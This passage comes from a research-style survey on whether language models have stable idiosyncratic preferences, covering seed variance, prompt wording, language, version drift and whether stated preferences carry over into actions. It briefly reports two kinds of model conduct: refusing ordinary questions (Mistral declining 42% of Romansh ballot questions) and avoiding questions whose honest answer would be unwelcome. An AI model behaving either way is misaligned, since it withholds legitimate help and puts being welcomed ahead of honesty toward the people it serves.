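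Pretraining data mattered as well as model size. One small model's pretraining included four passes over OpenMathInstruct1. It began RL with 62% of its answers in that dataset's format and 28% in TinyGSM's, but ended up using TinyGSM's. Another model, whose pretraining included eight passes, began with similar proportions but ended up using OpenMathInstruct1's format, with lower accuracy. Two base models can therefore start with a similar mix of formats and still diverge under the same later training.

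A stronger KL penalty (a β of 0.01 instead of 0.001) preserved some of the small model's English answers, as expected from the theory of the penalty. SFT on the model's own correct answers, restarting from the original base model each time, shifted the formats only mildly.

The size result is hard to apply to a choice of cheese. The format that most helps a model reach the right answer may change as the model grows, but growth doesn't make any cheese easier to name. A small model that Zhao and colleagues pretrained on TinyGSM alone is a closer parallel. It initially mixed single and double quotation marks around the descriptions in its programs, then settled on one kind during RL. Both kinds work equally well, so an arbitrary choice became fixed while the model was being trained on something else.

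### Are larger models more repetitive?

Size could also affect how often a model repeats its favourite answer, whatever that answer is. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) gave twenty assistant models 1,100 requests with many acceptable answers, such as naming an African capital or telling a riddle. It sampled ten replies from each model to each request at temperature 1 and used a classifier to count how many were meaningfully different.

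| Family | Different replies out of ten, from smallest to largest model |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2B: 5.66; 9B: 3.25; 27B: 3.03 |
| Llama 3 | 1B: 6.74; 3B: 5.10; 8B: 5.24; 70B: 2.49; 405B: 3.20 |
| Command R | R7B: 3.58; R: 2.68; R+: 2.79 |
| Gemini 2.0 | Flash-Lite: 2.83; Flash: 2.81; Pro: 2.25 |
| GPT-4o | mini: 2.65; full version: 2.88 |
| Claude 3.5 | Haiku: 1.94; Sonnet: 1.76 |

*For Gemini, GPT and Claude, the order follows the product names, since their makers don't publish sizes.*

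The smallest open models vary their answers far more than the largest ones, but Llama 405B gave more varied replies than Llama 70B, and GPT-4o gave more varied replies than its smaller version. The classifier used to measure variety agreed with human judgements only 79% of the time, so small differences are unreliable. Some of the small models' varied replies are also poor. Llama 1B had the most varied replies but scored below Llama 8B on a measure that combines variety with quality.

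Larger base models seem no less varied than smaller ones. In *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025), the larger of two OLMo base models was on average more novel than the smaller, and two Pythia base models showed the same pattern on most tests. That measure also counts quality, which favours the larger model. But the Olmo 3 models showed a similar pattern in their one-word answers. The 32-billion-parameter base model had slightly more entropy than the 7-billion-parameter one, while the final 32-billion-parameter assistant had less than the final 7-billion-parameter assistant. The larger Olmo 3 model therefore narrowed more during post-training.

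More capable models also tend to have stronger preferences. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had twenty models choose between pairs of tasks and then do the one they chose. They measured the strength of a model's preferences as the average distance between 50% and its fitted probabilities of choosing one task over another. Strength correlated with the models' scores on a general capability index, at 0.51 for answering questions and 0.55 for work tasks.

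Models with higher capability scores also had fewer cycles in their preferences. For questions, the correlation between capability and cycles was −0.67. For work tasks, the trend mostly disappeared when Wang and colleagues left out models that strongly favoured either the first or the second option.

A newer model can outscore a much larger old one, so capability isn't the same as size. The twenty models largely agreed about which kinds of question they preferred, with a median correlation of 0.79 between pairs of models. A larger model in the same family may therefore have stronger preferences, choosing its favourite more often, without having more unusual ones.

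### Where chance enters

A training program gets its random numbers from a generator, and a starting number called the seed determines the whole sequence. The program uses these numbers to set the network's small initial weights before pretraining and then to shuffle the documents, so a different seed changes the initial weights, the document order and the batches. Two SFT or DPO runs that start from identical base weights can still process the examples in different orders. RL also depends on which answers the model happens to sample.

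An untrained network already favours some tokens. In *SeedPrints*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave an untrained model 10,000 sequences of random tokens and recorded its most likely next token for each. About a fifth of the tokens made up roughly four fifths of these predictions. A network initialised with a different random seed favoured different tokens.

A chance preference for a token such as "gouda" in a model's starting weights seems to leave only a faint trace after training. Tong and colleagues trained models on about 10 billion tokens and compared each with its own starting weights. For the tokens that had stood out at the start, they ranked 10,000 sequences by how probable each made the token, before and after training. The correlation between the two rankings was only about 0.006, where 1 would mean the same order. That was enough for a statistical test to match each trained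 model to its own starting weights, but far too little to explain a favourite that comes up in 95 of 100 runs. If the starting weights affect favourites, they probably do so by changing what the network learns from its data.

### Repeating pretraining

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) tests how much the random seed changes a finished base model. It extends a series of open models to ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. All the runs used the same text and settings, but each had its own starting weights and data order.

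Runs of the same size reached similar accuracy on most multiple-choice tests, but they often chose different answers. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of matching answers and p_e is the share expected by chance. On two tests, kappa peaked at about 0.7 early in training and ended at about 0.5. With four options chosen equally often, p_e is 25%, and a kappa of 0.5 means two runs give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. These questions have correct answers, which should increase agreement between the runs, although models this small often don't know them.

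The tests in this study that come closest to measuring a preference are those for gender bias, such as whether a model assigns a higher probability to male or female words in a sentence. Results varied a lot between seeds, but van der Wal and colleagues suspect that unreliable tests caused much of the variation.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five runs at each size to measure how far apart the seeds' next-token probabilities were. Their measure is the average KL divergence between two runs, taken over many passages of text:

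D = E[KL(p_θ ‖ p_θ′)]

where θ and θ′ are the weights from two different seeds. The runs first became more alike, as they all learned which words are common. They then moved sharply apart while they learned to use context, and slowly came together again from about step 2,000 of 143,000. The larger models came together faster, while the smallest ended up about as far apart as they had started.

By the end of training, the runs agreed closely about frequent words and grammatical words such as "the", but much less about rare words and about nouns, verbs and adjectives. They disagreed more about rare words than they had before training, because untrained models give every token nearly the same probability and so start out in close agreement. Cheese names are mostly rare nouns, so runs with different seeds could plausibly differ on them.

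Commercial models may be less sensitive to the seed, because they are far larger than the models in these studies and Fehlauer and colleagues found more agreement at larger sizes. It is hard to guess whether that extends to rare nouns in a model a thousand times bigger. Van der Wal and colleagues mention another group's ten runs of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, but that group had not released its checkpoints.

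### Repeating post-training

Post-training takes less compute to repeat than pretraining, and two studies have repeated it and measured something close to a preference. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-7B and the 11-billion-parameter T5 three times each on the same data, using a different random seed each time. They then tested the models for 32 cognitive biases, such as letting an irrelevant number in the question influence an estimate. Some biases were similar across seeds, while others were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another.

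Itzhak and colleagues also swapped the two models' fine-tuning datasets. Models with the same base had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same fine-tuning data, so the researchers conclude that pretraining matters most. But OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as data, and siblings' base models are likely to be much more alike. The study is better evidence that a random seed can change how strong a bias is than that pretraining explains differences between siblings.

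Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, measured political opinions. They chose survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans give different answers, and trained three base models on answers with a chosen share from each party. They scored each model by how often it agreed with the Democrats:

agreement = n_D / (n_D + n_R)

where n_D and n_R count the answers that match each party's majority. In one series of Llama models, the score went from 0.00 to 0.99 as the share of Democratic answers in the SFT data rose from 0% to 100%.

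Liu and colleagues repeated five sequences of SFT, DPO and RL with three seeds each. The score's typical standard deviation between seeds was only 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and the sequence. Adding RL after SFT increased the standard deviation from 0.033 to 0.064 for Qwen and from 0.023 to 0.064 for OLMo, but reduced it for Llama. Adding DPO reduced the variation for all three models. They suggest that RL can be more variable because the model samples its own training answers.

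The data clearly matters more than the seed for the overall score, but individual answers can change between seeds without changing the score much. If each answer on a 100-question test were chosen at random from two parties' answers, the score would have a standard deviation of only 0.05 between seeds, because most of the changes would cancel out. Liu and colleagues also trained these opinions in directly, whereas a preference such as a favourite cheese is more likely to be a side effect of training.

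The clearest sign that chance can affect which option a model comes to prefer is the small experiment in which Qwen2.5 settled on different numbers in different runs, even though the rewards were equal. But the model was trained on only one artificial choice, and the runs also differed in the strength of the KL penalty.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies asked assistants that differed only in their random seed for a favourite cheese, number or colour. Researchers could do this by applying the same post-training recipe to one base model several times, with a different seed each time, and then asking each resulting model the same preference questions. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 would suit this test because its base model is public.

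With five seeds and 100 runs of each of the 96 questions in the One-Word Census, the test would need 48,000 short answers. The researchers could then compare the JSD between two seeds with the noise floor. If the seeds differed about as much as released siblings do, chance in post-training would be enough to explain differences of that size. If every seed named the same cheese, the cause of that choice would have to lie in the base model, the data or the recipe.

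The base model's probabilities should help predict which answers change from seed to seed. Suppose post-training shifts the logit gap between gouda and brie by a random amount with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2. If gouda starts ahead by 55% to 45%, a gap of about 0.2, roughly 16% of seeds would end up favouring brie, and two seeds would disagree about 27% of the time. If gouda starts ahead by 73% to 27%, a gap of 1, almost no seed would favour brie. Oak should therefore remain the favourite under every seed, while the favourite should often change when two options start close together. If it changed just as often when one option started far ahead, small random shifts would not be enough to explain it.

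Testing the effect of chance in pretraining requires a separate experiment that gives identical post-training to at least two base models made with the same recipe. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) identifies a suitable pair of 1-billion-parameter models in DataDecide, an open collection. One pair can show that two runs differ, but estimating how often chance changes a model's favourite would take more runs.

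## Whether preferences hold when the prompt changes

Most of the favourites described so far come from a single wording of the prompt. Claude Fable 5 named gouda eight times out of eight when told only to name a cheese in one word. People also ask about cheese in longer sentences, in other languages and while planning a dinner, and some want the model to order the cheese as well as name it. A preference could hold under one of these changes but not another, so we need separate tests for changes of wording, answer format and language, and for the change from answering a question to acting.

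### Fifty ways to ask

Blumer and colleagues used a language model to paraphrase the question "Which of these two names do you prefer?", giving them fifty versions. They tested five models on every version at temperature 1, using 200 pairs of numbers and 200 pairs of first names, with each pair in both orders. Each model therefore made 20,000 comparisons of numbers and 20,000 of first names.

Averaged over the fifty wordings, the models chose the larger number between 70% and 79% of the time, depending on the model. They chose the name more common among babies born in 2020 between 65% and 75% of the time. All five models lean the same way on both choices, so these preferences are reproducible but not specific to any one model.

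There are some large exceptions to the average. When asked which item it would "put first", Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always picked the name that comes first alphabetically, or the smaller number, which reverses its usual preference for large numbers. This makes sense because the new wording can be read as a question about sorting. "Please identify your preferred option among these two names" seems to mean the same as the original, but it produced some of the least consistent choices, with about 28% contradicting the best single ranking of the names. For other wordings the figure was as low as 10%, excluding one that made the model choose alphabetically almost every time.

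Blumer and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in win rates came from the wording and how much from the pair of items on offer.

| Model | Numbers: wording | Numbers: pair | Names: wording | Names: pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.5% | 9.9% | 6.7% | 42.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.2% | 4.4% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.6% | 13.4% | 5.0% | 16.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 8.6% | 4.1% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
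| Qwen 3.5 35B | 4.5% | 4.6% | 7.2% | 9.3% |

*Share of the variation from each source. The rest is noise from random sampling.*

Haiku's choices between numbers depended more on the wording than on the numbers, while its choices between names depended far more on the names. Haiku also tends to pick whichever name comes first, which may account for some of the 42.2%. For Gemini 3 Flash, the effect of wording on both kinds of choice was too small to distinguish from noise. A model's preferences can therefore be stable for names but not for numbers, so we can't infer much about one kind of item from a test on another.

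*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) estimated how much models would pay for hotel features. Rewording the scenarios hardly changed the estimates for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it changed GPT-4o's more and made some of Llama 3.3 70B's negative, as if the model would pay to avoid the feature. Even so, when Huang and colleagues measured travel and shopping preferences, the choice of model affected the results more than the wording did.

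### Dropping the one-word instruction

The One-Word Census told every model to reply with one word, and that instruction could have pushed models toward the obvious answer. Parikh tested this by asking all 105 models the same questions without the instruction and taking the first answer each model settled on in its reply.

| Leading answer | Share with the instruction | Share without it |
|---|---|---|
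| Oak | 94% | 95% |
| Rose | 93% | 85% |
| Apple | 83% | 84% |
| Blue | 81% | 77% |

The shared favourites don't depend on the instruction, except among painters. Picasso led with 59% of the one-word answers, but Vincent van Gogh led in the free replies, probably because "van Gogh" is awkward to give as one word.

The differences between models were less stable. Parikh ranked the models by how unusual their answers were in each version, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.58. A model that gives unusual one-word answers may therefore give ordinary answers in sentences. This matters more for our question than the stability of oak, because idiosyncratic preferences are by definition unusual. But a correlation between overall scores can't show which favourites changed. Fable 5, for example, might name gouda in both versions.

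### Free text and forced choices

An informal study on an online forum had GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 choose between two tasks at a time from a list of twelve, using two answer formats. Ten were tasks that Claude Opus 4 had liked most or least in Anthropic's tests, such as writing a short poem or designing a lethal virus. The other two were "Do nothing" and "Do anything you like". In one format, the models replied freely, and another model identified the task they had chosen. In the other, they had to fill in a structured reply that named one of the two options.

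The study's ratings come from a Bradley–Terry model in which doing nothing is set to zero. Each task's rating had the same sign for both models and in both formats, so a task that beat doing nothing in free text also beat it in the structured reply. But the sizes of the ratings changed, sometimes by more than sampling error could explain. One reason is that free text let the models refuse to choose between two harmful tasks. It also gave them more room to reason before answering.

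The agreement in sign is weak evidence of stability because the list consisted mostly of extreme cases, such as designing a virus, which a model should rank below doing nothing in any format. If format can change the size of a strong preference, it could plausibly reverse a slight one, such as a 55% to 45% preference for gouda over brie.

A forced choice can also hide a preference altogether. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) gave nine models 18 dilemmas with options labelled A and B. They ran each dilemma 40 times and swapped the labels in half of the runs. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B in all 40 runs. It therefore chose each option exactly 50% of the time, as a perfectly undecided model would.

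Won and colleagues measured how far a model's choices were from an even split with

extremity = average over dilemmas of 2 × |P − 0.5|

where P is the share of runs in which the model chose a particular option, whatever its label. Through Anthropic's command-line client, Opus scored 0.34 and gave mostly the same letter under both labellings in 61% of the dilemmas. Through the plain API it scored 0.66, and the share of such dilemmas fell to 39%. Turning on reasoning lowered that share to 22% but left the extremity about the same, at 0.64. DeepSeek V4 Flash went from 0.06 to 0.63 when Won and colleagues switched from a restricted client to one that allowed reasoning.

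Presenting the options in each order for half of the runs, as in the protocol for two siblings, keeps a habit of answering B from looking like a preference. But it can make the habit look like indifference, so a tester should also report the results for each order separately. It is no cause for concern if the same letter wins a majority in both orders on a few dilemmas, since a truly undecided model would show this pattern on about a third of all dilemmas.

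### Other languages

Some models' opinions are much more consistent across languages than others'. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compared how eight models voted on Swiss ballot questions in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes and Claude on 93.8%, but Llama did so on only 58.3% and Mistral on 50.0%. Mistral voted yes 17% of the time in German and 82% of the time in Romansh. That difference is partly due to refusals, because Mistral declined to answer 42% of the Romansh questions. Counting those refusals as no votes would lower the Romansh figure to about 48%.

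Preferences between outcomes such as receiving a kayak also seem to hold when the prompt changes. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) summarises earlier work in which these preferences stayed coherent after translation into seven languages and after changes to capitalisation, phrasing and option labels.

There is less evidence about trivial favourites. Bruckner asked for numbers, colours and animals in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, but did not compare a model's answers between languages. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) reports that some models' random numbers were systematically less varied in some languages than in others. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026), a classifier could still tell eight sources apart better than chance after the researchers translated the prompts into Persian and Mandarin. This shows that models differ from each other in those languages too, but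 a model's favourites may still change with the language.

I expect a model's favourite cheese to be less stable across languages than its political opinions. French text about cheese discusses different cheeses from English text, so pretraining would give the model different leading candidates in each language.

### From answering to acting

A model may state one preference and act on another. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) looked for such gaps by asking models about a general principle and then about specific cases. For example, they asked whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then whether a car should swerve away from five pedestrians if it would hit one or two other people instead. Small changes to a case often changed the model's choice.

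These results are weaker evidence of inconsistency than they seem. Hitting two people is worse than hitting one, so a consistent model could treat the cases differently. In another example, the general question was whether *people* value looks over money in a partner, while the specific one had the model choose a partner in the role of a man called Peter. A model could answer these differently without contradicting itself. The specific cases were also hypothetical, so they did not test what a model actually does.

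Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested models in conditions closer to real use. They took a list of 72 organisations and other entities, asked five models from two developers which they preferred in every possible pair, and calculated a ranking from the answers. In separate conversations, they then asked the models for help with other tasks.

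| Behaviour | Relation to stated preferences |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two entities to donate to | Correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Dividing $100,000 between 36 entities | Correlation of 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing to give donation advice | More refusals for less preferred entities (0.57 to 0.83) |
| Answering reading questions to win money for an entity | Slightly more accurate for preferred entities in two models, the reverse in one, no clear effect in two |
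| Longer tasks using software tools | No effect found |

The models weren't told to act on their preferences, and the advice came from new conversations, so they couldn't have been repeating their earlier answers. But recommending one of two entities is very similar to saying which one you prefer. The donation prompt also acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to apply their own tastes. As the tasks became less like the original question, the relation between preferences and behavior weakened and then disappeared. A model that prefers gouda would probably recommend it to a user, but we shouldn't expect it to write a worse essay about brie.

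Wang and colleagues had models choose between tasks and then do the ones they chose. Some choices were between a shorter and a longer version of the same job. For the same amount of output, models tended to choose the shorter version more often when the job was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors.

The same study also links what models write freely with what they choose. Wang and colleagues let models write whatever they liked, then created questions that would call for similar texts. Nearly every model preferred these questions to real ones from Quora. The models also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. Such questions rated 310 Elo points below comparable ones, which corresponds to being chosen over them about 14% of the time.

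Having to do the task makes the choice less hypothetical, but the model names its choice before it does any work. Wang and colleagues didn't include a condition in which the model was only asked for an opinion, so we can't tell whether it would have chosen differently. Their results show that models have preferences when their choices have consequences, but Slama and colleagues' design is better for testing whether a preference carries over from one setting to another.

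### What models write about without a topic

Another approach removes as much of the prompt as possible. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave sixteen open models openings with no topic, such as "Actually," or a single punctuation mark. They also left out the chat template, the hidden markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. In 16,000 texts per model, they found clear differences between model families. Programming and mathematics made up more than half of the texts from OpenAI's GPT-OSS models. Llama's most common topic was literature, at 9.1%. DeepSeek wrote about religion more often than the others, and Qwen often produced multiple-choice exam questions.

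Models from the same family were much more alike. Kwon and Zou measured how often each model wrote about each subject, then scored the similarity of each pair as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). The two sizes of GPT-OSS scored 0.94, and two versions of Qwen3-235B, one of which reasons before answering, scored 0.93. The DeepSeek models were less similar to each other. Subjects are broad categories, so two models that write about literature equally often could still favour different poets.

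These preferences mostly disappear when the chat template is restored. When the models received an opening such as "Let's think step by step." as a chat message, they tended to ask what the user wanted to think about. They responded differently again when Wang and colleagues told them in a chat that they could write about anything. A judge model labelled 336 of the 400 resulting essays "contemplative", and memory and attention were among the common themes. When the models could instead use software tools in their free time, they chose different activities. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often drew mathematical patterns, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. It is hard to say which of these settings shows what a model really likes to do.

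### Do models have only context?

Microsoft's *Models don’t have preferences, they have context* (2026) objects to asking models for favourites in an empty chat. Its main example is a model that recommends React, a popular tool for building websites, when it knows nothing about the user's project. If the project already contains files for Svelte, a rival tool, the model recommends Svelte. The article concludes that the supposed preference was only an average of the training data.

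This example doesn't settle much, because the files change which answer is correct. Even a programmer who loves React would recommend Svelte for a project that already uses it. A better argument for the same conclusion is that a model only ever computes the probability of an answer in some context c, written P(gouda | c). An empty chat is just one value of c, and an unusual one in practice. If a paraphrase, a client or a chat template can change the answer, there seems to be no reason to call the answer in an empty chat the model's own. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the preferences a model displays may belong to the persona it has adopted.

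A chat that looks empty may contain hidden text. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) sent a one-line question to many models through OpenRouter and checked how many input tokens each service billed. The count was 12 for GPT-4o and 1,247 for Grok 4.7, so someone had added a long text to Grok's prompt that the user couldn't see. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 could give the current date, which wasn't in the visible prompt, but GPT-5.6 could not. Sibling models can therefore receive different hidden text, and some differences between their favourites could come from that text instead of from training.

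The argument is right that every favourite depends on context, but that doesn't mean the context explains the answer. Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 tended to answer the same visible question about cheese differently, which an average of the internet can't explain. Hidden prompts might explain that difference, but they can't explain differences between open models that researchers run themselves. The published versions of Olmo 3 differ only in their weights, and they give different distributions of answers to the same questions.

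A model's pattern of answers also persists through some changes to the system prompt. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh recorded how often each of 94 models gave each answer with no system prompt. Fourteen of the models then answered 31 of the questions again, twice each, and Parikh tried to identify each model from its new answers. This worked 98% of the time with no system prompt, 89% with "You are a helpful assistant" and 86% when the prompt gave the model the identity of a friendly assistant called Ava. Guessing would be right about 1% of the time. The method combines many answers, so any one favourite could still have changed, but most of the pattern must have remained.

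Models can differ in how they respond to the same context. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested thirty models on choices between short-term and long-term options, and found that the same added context could push different model families in opposite directions. This difference is hard to explain by the context alone.

A preference can be stable within one class of prompts and absent outside it. "Fable 5 prefers gouda" is too broad a claim, but researchers can test whether Fable 5 names gouda when asked for a cheese in one word, in English, with no other context, and then try to extend the claim to other prompts.

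### Reporting the range

To extend a claim about a model's preference to other prompts, a tester should define the class of prompts the claim is meant to cover and sample from it, rather than repeat one wording. Suppose a model names gouda in 80% of runs on average, but its true share varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. A hundred runs of a single wording would typically miss the overall average by about 24 points, however precisely they measured the share for that wording. Five runs of each of twenty wordings, also a hundred runs in total, would typically miss by about 6.

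The tester also has to separate the effect of wording from sampling noise. If each wording gets n runs, p̄ is the average share of gouda and V is the variance of the observed shares between wordings, then the variance due to the wording is approximately

σ² = [nV − p̄(1 − p̄)] / (n − 1)

With 20 runs per wording and an average of 80%, chance alone would produce an observed standard deviation of about 9 points across wordings. An observed standard deviation of 25 points would mean a real one of about 24.

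The report should give the average share of gouda answers, the spread across wordings, and the number of wordings under which gouda was the most common answer. Free replies, other languages and added system prompts need separate results, because pooling them could hide where the preference disappears. For example, the report might state that gouda was the most common answer under 18 of 20 English wordings, but under only 3 of 20 when the user had mentioned making pizza. The pizza result would show that the preference has a limited range, but would be no reason to dismiss the first result.

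To compare two sibling models, researchers should give both the same prompts and report for how many of them the first model named gouda more often than the second. Which model names gouda more often may well vary less across prompts than either model's own share. If asking for a pizza recipe lowers one model's share of gouda answers from 95% to 40% and the other's from 30% to 5%, neither has a fixed preference for gouda, but the first is still more likely to name it.

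## Whether preferences last from one version to the next

A tester who repeats the cheese question next year may be talking to a different model, because the same product name can point to new weights. A numbered successor such as Claude Fable 5.1 is also a different checkpoint from Fable 5. A preference can't fade while the weights stay fixed, because the same input gives the same probabilities, apart from small numerical differences. The model's answers can still change if the company edits a hidden prompt, rounds the weights or alters a default setting. Measuring one checkpoint twice therefore tests how consistently the company serves it, while comparing it with a successor tests which preferences survive new training. Bruckner avoided mixing the two by excluding model names that developers can redirect to new weights, such as those ending in "latest".

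### Asking the same models again

In July 2026 Parikh asked 44 models 31 of the census questions, four times each. Three of the models were no longer on the service by autumn. The other 41 answered the questions again in September and early October.

The pooled answers changed barely more than they would from resampling alone (0.031 bits per question against 0.028). The most common answer changed for only two questions, from sapphire to diamond for gemstones and from ant to butterfly for insects. The gemstone change needs little explanation, because diamond makes up 30% of the gemstone answers in the full census and sapphire 27%, so a few answers could reverse their order.

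This is good evidence that the common answers were steady for three months, but it is weak evidence about any single model. If one model switched from gouda to cheddar and another did the opposite, the pooled answers would stay the same. A switch that no other model offset would be almost as hard to see. If cheddar made up 80% of the pooled answers and gouda the rest, and one of the 41 models changed completely from gouda to cheddar, the pooled distribution would move by only about 0.0007 bits, a fortieth of the noise.

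Comparing a model's answers to a single question wouldn't help much either, since there are only four answers from each period. If a model said "gouda" four times in July and "cheddar" four times in September, shuffling those eight answers would split them as cleanly once in 35 tries. With 1,271 combinations of model and question, some clean splits could appear by chance. A better test would average each model's JSD over all 31 questions and compare that average with the averages from shuffled data. Parikh's transcripts are public and dated, so anyone could run it.

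Bruckner measured stability only over a short period and lists drift over several months as unmeasured. Parikh cites earlier work that repeated a fixed set of prompts and found changes in ChatGPT's behaviour within months. But ChatGPT is a product name that can cover different models, so new weights could have caused those changes.

### From one release to the next

Parikh ordered 58 models from six families by release date and checked whether their surprisal rose or fell. In four families it tended to fall, meaning that later models gave more common answers.

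| Family | Earlier model | Later model | Correlation with release order | Correlation within one size class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.5 Pro: 2.11 | 3.6 Flash: 1.13 | −0.95 | −0.89 (Flash models) |
| Grok | 4.20: 1.82 | 4.5: 1.17 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| GPT | GPT-3.5: 2.06 | GPT-6.1 Sol: 1.24 | −0.47 | −0.47 |
| Qwen | 2.5 72B: 1.98 | 3.8 2.4T: 1.20 | not reported | −0.70 (larger models) |
| Claude | 3 Haiku: 2.29 | Opus 4.5: 1.00 | −0.53, up to Opus 4.8 | +0.40 (larger models, all releases) |

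*Surprisal in bits. A negative correlation means that later models gave more common answers.*

Some of these series are short. The census has only five Grok models, and five models in random order would give a correlation of −0.60 or lower about 18% of the time. The sixth family, DeepSeek, shows no steady trend, because V3.2 gave much less common answers than the models before and after it.

Claude models gave increasingly common answers up to Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7, which have the two lowest scores in the census. The fifth generation partly reversed this trend. Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.5 scored between 1.67 and 1.98 bits, but Sonnet 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 stayed between 1.19 and 1.35.

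A model's name is a poor predictor of where its successor will score. Sol's score fell from 1.94 bits in GPT-5.6 to 1.37 in GPT-6 and 1.24 in GPT-6.1, while Luna scored 1.60 in both GPT-5.6 and GPT-6. Luna was the most conventional of the three GPT-5.6 models and the least conventional of the three GPT-6 models, even though its score did not change.

Surprisal can fall even if a model's favourites stay the same. Later models repeat themselves more, which lowers the score. GPT-3.5 averaged 2.6 different answers in eight runs, and GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 1.7. Reasoning may also account for some of the fall, because it makes answers more conventional and older models such as GPT-3.5 don't have it.

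The fall was larger on questions where nearly all models agree. In categories where one answer makes up at least 80% of the total, the average fell from 1.04 bits for the oldest model in each family to 0.48 for the newest. In categories where no answer exceeds 40%, it fell from 2.90 to 2.51. Newer models are therefore more likely to say "oak", but still differ a good deal over virtues and countries.

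A favourite seems more likely to last from one version to the next if most models share it. For example, the GPT models from 5.1 to 5.5 all kept 7 as their favourite number in Bruckner's data, but their most frequent animal differed. Four models from one company are a small sample, though, and GPT-5.5 only weakly favoured its most frequent animal, the giraffe. A habit can also grow between releases, as mentions of goblins did from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5.

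Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the share of answers that differ from the most common one fell from 41% to 30%, so at least 11 in every 100 answers must have moved to the common choice. Parikh doesn't say whether gouda was one of the answers that changed, but the published transcripts include the cheese question.

### Why the general trend disappears

Across all six families, surprisal tended to be lower in later releases. The correlation with release order was −0.27 after Parikh subtracted each family's average, and shuffling the order within families gave a p-value of 0.042. But each family includes models of different sizes, so a difference in size between releases could look like a change over time. When Parikh followed small and larger models separately, the correlation shrank to −0.12 and was no longer significant.

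Claude accounts for much of the difference. Its series begins with Claude 3 Haiku, a small model with high surprisal. Among the nine Claude models up to Opus 4.8, the correlation is −0.53, but it shrinks to −0.18 without the two Haiku models. With only the larger models included, the series starts with Opus 4.1, which scored only 1.32 bits, and ends with several higher scores from the fifth generation. Surprisal in the larger Claude models therefore rises over time and offsets the falls in GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen.

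The trend returns, at −0.40, when Claude is left out, but Parikh chose that exclusion after seeing the results. The safer interpretation, which Parikh shares, is that four families moved toward the common answers and Claude did not keep doing so to the end. A later release date does not in itself make a model more conventional, and a developer can evidently reverse the direction within a generation, intentionally or not.

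The census might influence later models. Parikh points out that a model can raise its score only by giving answers that other models don't, and predicts that answers will become more varied after publication than the earlier trend suggests. This prediction assumes that developers will care about the score.

### What a family keeps

Although favourites change between versions, a model's answers still give some indication of its family. Bruckner's method of guessing a model's family from its answers was right 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance. It correctly identified 10 of 12 GLM models (from the Chinese company Zhipu) and 13 of 16 Mistral models, but only 7 of 12 Llama models and 6 of 11 Gemini models.

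The resemblance is mostly between close neighbours. Bruckner also sorted all the models into 19 groups by similarity and compared the groups with the real families. The agreement was 0.023 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. It was low partly because one of the 19 labels covers 17 unrelated models. It could also be low because each release resembles the one before it while the first and last have little in common, but this analysis didn't test that.

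A second test counts how often two models give the same uncommon answer, with more weight for rarer answers. Among the real models, pairs within a family scored 6.01 higher on average than other pairs. The difference was 2.66 among Parikh's simulated models, which kept each real model's general habits but not its particular words. More than half of the family resemblance therefore comes from the particular words the models share, such as two related models both naming mango.

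There are hints that this resemblance carries over from one version to the next. In a less strict test of individual pairs of models, some of the strongest matches were GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Sol, Llama 3.3 with Llama 4, and the largest Hermes 3 model with the largest Hermes 4. However, unrelated models can also match on that test if both prefer obscure answers, and no pair passed the stricter version.

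Further training by another company can preserve or erase a model's resemblance to the family it came from. Cogito v2.1, which Deep Cogito trained from a DeepSeek V3 base, is closest to three DeepSeek models, at distances of 0.268 to 0.308 bits in Bruckner's data. The median distance between different models is 0.463 bits. Nvidia's Nemotron model is based on Llama, but its answers ended up closer to Qwen's. It is 0.303 bits from the nearest Qwen models, about as close as Cogito is to the DeepSeek models.

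If Nvidia's heavy post-training used replies written by Qwen models, that would explain why the answers moved toward Qwen in particular. But comparing the answers can't show where the training data came from.

### Preferences between tasks

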